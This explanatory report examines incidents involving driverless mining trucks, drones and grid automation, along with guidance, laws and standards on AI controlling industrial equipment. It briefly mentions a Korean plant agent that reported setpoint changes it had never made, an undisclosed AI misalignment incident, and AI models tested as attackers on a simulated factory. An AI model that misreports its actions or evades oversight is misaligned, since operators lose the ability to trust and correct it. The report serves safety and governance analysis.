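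A similar restart damaged an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. During a communications outage, the operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. When the connection returned, a driverless truck waiting to be loaded began reversing, and the operator couldn't move the excavator's arm out of the way in time. RSHQ's *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023), from the state's mining safety regulator, records damage to a cylinder but no injuries. The chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage.

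At both mines, the trucks stopped safely, but the automatic restart created the danger. A driverless machine therefore needs both a fallback and a rule for ending it, such as requiring a person to confirm first that the area is clear.

### Sound decisions that combine badly

On 10 July 2024, the grid in northern Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces most of the loss to two automatic rules.

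One incident involved the power grid. When a fault disconnects a line, equipment at each end tries to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts to reconnect caused more faults, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds.

Under the other rule, many of the data centres counted voltage dips and, typically after three in one minute, switched to backup power until someone reconnected them manually. This protects computers and cooling equipment from an unstable supply. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at almost the same moment.

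Voltage rose to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators had to bring it down. The frequency rose only slightly, and the incident caused no major problems. No AI was involved, but AI systems that share a threshold could cause the same kind of synchronised response.

Either the data centres or the grid companies could have prevented most of the loss. By NERC's timings, no one-minute period contained more than four dips, so data centres set to disconnect after five would have stayed connected. If the grid companies had spaced their rounds of reconnection attempts more than a minute apart, the count would have stayed at two. NERC advised grid companies to consider such customers when they configure automatic reconnection, to model how large sites respond to faults, and to agree on how fast those sites may reconnect.

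A similar loss, also of about 1,500 MW according to Utility Dive, followed in 2025, and a much larger one occurred on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), prepared for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, describes how a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line and repeated attempts to reconnect the line failed. About 2,970 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused roughly another 1,100 MW to switch over about a minute later. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW, its largest ever.

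PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned within half an hour. The timing would fit the counting rule seen in 2024, but the preliminary findings don't confirm that it applied here. NERC is now drafting rules for large computing sites. The first set will not require sites to stay connected through a minimum voltage dip. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027, three years after the first event.

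AI could make such interactions harder to foresee. In thousands of simulations described in RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, the grid began to perform worse as more of its operators used AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those that had it.

People and machines can also collide when each follows a valid plan. At a Western Australian mine, the control room sent a driverless truck around a turning loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not expect the truck to turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

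A display in the cart showed the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware of it. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the incident to the process for planning and assigning roads in the control system. A mine could avoid a similar incident by keeping a new road closed to driverless trucks until someone has marked it on the ground.

NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* reports similar problems in New South Wales. Piled-up material blocked the excavator operator's view of the dozers, and the operator and the person controlling them spoke but did not establish where all the dozers were.

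### Outside manipulation

None of these incidents involved an attacker. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has tested AI models as attackers in an isolated laboratory modelled on a manufacturing plant, according to Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*. The models achieved all eight objectives, but people approved every action that could have a physical effect. The tests suggest that AI could help intruders, but they don't measure how easily an intruder could mislead an AI agent that already runs a plant.

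Falsifying temperatures or inspection results can harm a factory without damaging its equipment, because customers can't trust the affected batch of goods. The article recommends limiting agents' permissions and keeping independent measurements of production. These measurements would also help catch an ordinary sensor fault, like the one in RISE's timber dryer.

AI can also be wrongly suspected of causing an incident. After outages at several US organisations in November 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's view that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* instead reports that the aviation regulator's disruption followed a router installation, JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Microsoft had too little network capacity.

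| Incident | Route to harm | Harm | Limit that failed or was missing | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 (LLM agent) | Wrong decision | Lost bookings | Restricted access, confirmation, separate backups | Not stated |
| Ocado, 2021 | Unknown | Fire, cancelled orders | Separation of robots | Not stated |
| Oregon drones, 2024 | False data | Two drones crashed | Independent proof of landing | Several sensor inputs |
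| Arizona drones, 2025 | Outdated data | Two drone strikes, battery fire | Up-to-date obstacle check | Internal review |
| Western Australian trucks, 2021 report | Incomplete data | None, near miss | Confirmation before restart | Mines told to define safe states |
| Goonyella, 2023 report | Incomplete data | Damaged excavator | Confirmation before restart | Mines advised to review restarts |
| Water cart | Bad combination | Minor injuries, damaged truck | Markings for the new junction | Not stated |
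| Virginia, 2024 | Bad combination | 1,500 MW lost, no major disruption | Coordination of automatic rules | Advice to grid companies |
| Virginia, 2026 | Bad combination | 3,800 MW lost, no major disruption | Required tolerance of voltage dips | Rules in preparation |

### What case reports leave out

A list of accidents isn't enough to calculate an accident rate. The mining regulators' reports describe collisions but not the distance driven, while EACON's figures give the distance but not the collisions. Two collisions a year would be a poor record for ten trucks but might be a good one for 2,500.

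Many incidents never receive a public investigation. Western Australian mines must report serious accidents with driverless trucks to the regulator, but these reports are not routinely published, according to the blog Failure First. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020), a thesis that describes itself as the first evaluation of its kind, appeared 12 years after Komatsu began selling driverless haul trucks. The NTSB declined to investigate one of Amazon's drone incidents, according to the FLYING headline *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

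Without a full investigation, the basic facts of an incident can remain unclear. In May 2024, a collision involving one of Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Western Australia affected 22 wagons and three locomotives. According to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*, the driverless train ran into a stationary one, and the national transport safety bureau did not follow up the accident. But *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia* cites the rail regulator as saying that the driverless train had broken down and a recovery train hit it, in which case the driverless system may not have caused the collision.

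Near misses are even less likely to become public. The DMIRS report on the two restarting trucks is an exception, and it suggests that earlier communication failures may have made staff less alert to the danger. Other mines could have learned from those warnings only if someone had published them. Crash statistics also omit near misses, such as Waymo's at the freeway closure.

Databases of AI incidents fill only some of these gaps, because their entries depend on press coverage and on what counts as AI. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-written summary, attributes the Oregon crashes to "an AI malfunction". It also states as fact that removing the backup sensors contributed, which Amazon disputes. Records that classify incidents differently can omit AI's role altogether. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic)* (2026) sorts 15 major blackouts of 2025 into categories such as extreme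 weather and control-system malfunction but has none for AI, so a bad decision by an AI dispatcher would probably count as a control-system malfunction.

Developers of AI agents have no settled practice for reporting incidents either. After researchers published a case that OpenAI had not disclosed, the company said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

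Case reports also miss the accidents that automation prevents, which only a comparison can reveal. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that severe injuries were 40 per cent lower at the sites with robots, but less severe injuries were 77 per cent higher, partly because people worked faster. If a conventional warehouse had 10 severe and 30 lesser injuries a year, these percentages would imply 6 and 53 at a similar site with robots, raising the total from 40 to 59.

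## Laws, standards and official guidance

Only voluntary guidance directly addresses whether an AI may control industrial equipment without a person's approval. What binding law requires mostly depends on whether the AI performs a safety function, such as stopping a press when someone reaches into it. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires a plant to follow them.

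### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and two other US agencies published principles for AI in operational technology (OT) with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise operators to "limit active control" of OT by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They don't define "limit", so operators could read this as a near-ban on closed-loop AI or as a request for narrow permissions. The second reading fits the rest of the text better, because the agencies also give advice for AI that is already changing control logic. They say such a system should call in a person when the plant crosses a safety threshold or enters a different state, or when another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

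The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because the models can invent plausible but false information. The Korean agent did this when it reported setpoint changes it had never made. The agencies don't define a safety decision. Restarting a tripped reactor clearly is one, and adjusting a test chamber's humidity usually isn't. Raising a reactor's feed may be one, depending on how close the reactor is to its limits.

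Most of the other advice concerns safeguards outside the AI itself. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The AI also needs its own identity in the logs, separate from any person's or machine's account. If it uses an operator's login, investigators can't tell afterwards whether the AI or the operator changed a setpoint.

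The agencies want the plant to push data out to the AI, preferably through one-way transfers, so that the AI has no persistent access to the OT network. This works well for an AI that only gives advice. An agent that changes setpoints also has to send commands into the network, but the agencies don't describe a route for them. A plant can run the agent inside the OT network, as the Korean plant did, or pass its commands through a restricted gateway like the one Du and colleagues recommend.

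The agencies first ask operators to check whether an established technology would do the job. Their worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and has read-only access to plant data. The example includes targets for downtime and maintenance costs and a cap on network use. They give no such example for an AI that controls equipment, where operators need more help.

The agencies also advise buyers to demand contracts that let them switch off AI features and that require the supplier to tell them if it learns that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action.

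The guidance creates no legal duties. The press release from NSA (2025), one of the US agencies, is also milder than the guidance, with a call for a human in the loop in "critical decisions". A manager who read only the release could conclude that routine setpoint changes need no human involvement.

### Later guidance on agents

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, including CISA and NSA, published advice on LLM agents that is stricter than the December principles. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. The advice is mainly for office IT, though, and refers readers to the December principles for governance in operational technology.

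The agencies recommend that several agents agree on an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve one with high stakes. OperAItor's results with a language-model judge suggest that agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model.

Some of the IT advice suits a plant well, such as checking an agent's permission at every action instead of only at start-up, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs. Other advice needs adapting. The agencies want an uncertain agent to stop and ask a person, but a chemical process continues while the agent waits, so a plant also needs a fallback.

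US agencies have since added two voluntary documents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents. NSA has also advised the owners of defence-related operational technology to adopt "zero trust", in which a network continuously verifies every user, device and message, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Zero trust can keep out an impostor posing as an AI agent, but it does not stop a bad command sent by the real agent.

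A search for "artificial intelligence" may miss newer US guidance. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply or use AI in the EU, and most of its requirements concern systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list does not include refineries, chemical plants or mines.

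The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitoring. By that description, an EU version of Swissgrid's Autopilot would probably fall outside the class, because a grid cannot run without balancing. The definition in the main text, as adopted in 2024, is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Only the main text is binding, so an operator can't safely rely on the preamble alone.

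For a high-risk system, the Act requires human oversight but not approval of every action. The supplier has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Human oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy, and the company using the system must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An agent that acts alone while a person watches could therefore comply, but studies of operators give reason to doubt that watching is enough when errors are rare or happen quickly.

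Suppliers of high-risk infrastructure AI assess their own systems against these requirements, without an outside body. They must also keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days of learning about it. Regulators would then learn of some incidents that now go unreported, though the Act does not require them to publish the reports.

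None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but they were postponed by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. For infrastructure and the other uses on the same list, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another law firm, Cobalt, explains that the duties were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines that companies need were not ready.

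The delay may last longer for equipment already running. The Act generally exempts systems that entered the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards (systems for public authorities have a separate deadline). A controller sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for its whole working life. Companies will have to decide whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

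### The EU Machinery Regulation

According to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. Cobalt, however, lists machinery among the products that must meet the AI Act's own requirements from August 2028. Social Europe's account is more likely to be right because it describes the legal mechanism in detail, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also treats machinery as a special case.

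An article in Social Europe argues that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific duties equivalent to the AI Act's, which leaves workers with less protection in the meantime. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed.

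The gap is real but smaller than this suggests. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, already covers safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their manufacturer cannot simply declare that they comply, and must have an independent body assess them. The regulation's requirements for control systems include the following:

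- A self-evolving system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Such a record would help to explain the forklift's failure.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if this could create a hazard.

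The regulation also allows a remote supervisor to start a driverless mobile machine, stop it or move it to safety only when the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through cameras. A rule like this might have prevented the near miss in Western Australia, where staff unintentionally restarted two trucks from the control system.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", which leaves major uncertainty about what the term covers. A controller that keeps learning during operation clearly qualifies. Most industrial models, however, are trained before deployment and then stay fixed until the next version. If such a model does not count, a manufacturer could avoid the mandatory outside assessment by freezing the model, even though a frozen model can misread a scene just as badly.

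### What safety standards require of software

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants such as refineries. Both affect AI through their requirements for safety software, though neither regulates AI specifically.

Software fails when it meets conditions that its developers handled wrongly, rather than through wear, and it fails every time those conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore concentrates on how software is developed. It requires developers to analyse the hazards, specify exactly what each safety function must do, and trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. After any change, they must determine which parts to verify again. The required methods become stricter as the safety integrity level rises.

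A learned model fits this process poorly. Nobody writes a requirement for each of its millions of parameters, so there is nothing to trace. A common measure of testing, the share of code that the tests have run, is also of little use for a neural network. The network performs the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it handles the next input. Retraining changes parameters throughout the network, so engineers can't limit new tests to the part that changed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upward, so a developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice.

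Testing on a large number of realistic emergencies is a possible alternative. If a system handles n independent emergencies without a failure, its failure probability p is below a given value, at 95 per cent confidence, once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 29 emergencies for p = 0.1, the weakest result that meets level 1. It takes 299 for level 2 and 2,995 for level 3. A simulator can produce that many in a day, but the calculation holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble those the plant will face. The count also has to restart from zero for each new version of the model.

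IEC 61511 matters more for agents that only choose setpoints, because it covers the relationship between ordinary control and the safety system. The two must be separate enough that a fault in one does not disable the other. An agent that sets a dryer's temperature belongs to ordinary control, and so does its action check unless the plant builds the check to the safety standard. Two limits then apply to the risk calculation:

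- The plant may not assume that ordinary control causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.
- It may credit a protective function in ordinary control with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, however well the function performs in tests.

The standard also requires plants to compare the actual number of demands on the safety system with the number they assumed.

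US law gives such standards some force. The workplace safety regulator OSHA requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to follow recognised good engineering practice. These plants must also document the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and review changes in technology or procedures before making them. Giving an agent control of a setpoint is such a change, but once the plant has approved it, the agent's individual moves within the documented limits need no further review.

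### New standards for AI in safety systems

The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have started to address the mismatch. Their technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI by how well existing methods can verify it. Current safety standards are enough for some simple models. Others need more evidence, for example about the training data. For the rest, no known set of methods is sufficient.

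The report separately grades how the AI is used, from making automatic decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety because other equipment isolates it. Between these is AI that is not part of a safety function but affects one indirectly, for example by increasing the demands on it. Most supervisory agents belong in this group, which neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation treats as a separate category.

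One of its proposals is to pair a learned model with a conventional monitor that can override it and bring the equipment to a safe state. Engineers can then verify the monitor with established methods. This is the same principle as a separate action check, and it works only for hazards that a simple monitor can detect. A pressure limit is easy to monitor, but reliably detecting that a camera has missed a pedestrian may itself require a learned model.

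The technical report contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC intend a follow-up specification, TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements that developers can meet and assessors can check.

### Grid reliability rules

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for large power companies in the US. Its security standards, known as CIP, mostly predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, according to a commentary on Energy Central. Utilities still can't use AI wherever they like, according to the commentary, because they have to consider the risks it brings to systems that monitor or control the grid.

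Whether these standards apply to an AI system depends largely on how quickly it could harm the grid. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could do so within 15 minutes. An agent that adjusts a large generator's output would normally meet this test, but one that plans next month's maintenance would not. If the standards apply, the company has to control access to the computer running the AI and document software changes. These rules protect the computer from intruders, but they don't cover whether the AI makes good decisions.

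In January 2026 NERC published a review of the CIP standards. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* describes the review's main concerns, including the growing importance of smaller sites with weaker security requirements. In a ranking of risks that Texas RE presented in July, attacks on AI tools came 18th, two places above slow regulation. That entry does not cover bad decisions by a company's own AI, which need different protection.

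NERC's other standards don't require a person to approve every command. Certified operators must staff the control rooms, but for decades software has adjusted generators every few seconds without their approval. Companies also use automatic schemes that disconnect generators or customers in an emergency, and the regional coordinator must review these schemes before they go into service. NERC defines such a scheme as one that responds to "predetermined" conditions. A learned controller that decides for itself what counts as an emergency fits that definition badly, so it is unclear whether it would need the same review.

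### Trimming a setpoint and overriding a shutdown

Suppose one agent can move a steam dryer's setpoint between 148 and 152 °C without approval, and a second agent can reopen the steam valve after the safety system has closed it because the dryer overheated.

| Rule | Moving the setpoint within its band | Overriding the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance (voluntary) | Acceptable with limits, fallback and separate logs | Almost certainly not for a language model; a person in the loop for other AI |
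| May 2026 agent guidance (voluntary) | Acceptable if the task is low-risk | Human approval |
| EU AI Act (binding from December 2027) | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if the dryer is part of listed infrastructure; oversight, but no approval of each action |
| EU Machinery Regulation (binding from January 2027) | Self-evolving control must stay within the machine's defined task | No changes that could create a hazard; outside assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
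| IEC 61511 (standard) | Agent counts as a possible cause of accidents | Strict control of any bypass |
| OSHA rule (binding at US sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals) | Review before the agent starts, then free movement within documented limits | Procedures must assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators |

The first agent faces few obstacles. The plant still has to review it to establish that no temperature in the band is dangerous, even with a damp sensor or an unusual product. But none of these rules specifies how wide the band may be, how often the agent may change the setpoint or whether anyone outside the company should check the limits. Two plants with the same dryer could therefore comply with very different limits.

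The second agent is unacceptable under most of the rules, though for different reasons. It conflicts most strongly with IEC 61511, under which equipment should stay in its safe state until someone resets it. The standard treats any override as a bypass that needs authorisation, controlled access and other protection while it lasts. An agent with standing permission to override would defeat the separation between control and safety.

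Plants have legitimate reasons to bypass a shutdown. A pump that trips on low flow could never start without a bypass, because there is no flow until it runs. Engineers handle this by building a timed override with fixed conditions into the safety system. An agent could safely ask for such an override as long as the safety system, or a person with a key, decides whether to grant it.

The EU rules have a gap that a supplier could exploit. They apply the strictest checks to AI that performs a safety function. The second agent doesn't perform one, because the conventional safety system detects the heat and closes the valve, but the agent can undo the result. If a plant adds the agent years after buying the dryer, the original manufacturer's assessment doesn't cover it. The Machinery Regulation treats an owner who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, as its new manufacturer.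 However, a change counts as substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain additional protection, and the owner is the first to judge whether it does.

All of these rules, apart from parts of the grid standards, also assess one system or site at a time. A thousand small sites could therefore all comply and still cause a sudden jump in demand together, like the home batteries that start charging at the same price. NERC's planned rules for large computing sites address a similar problem, but only for sites that are individually large.
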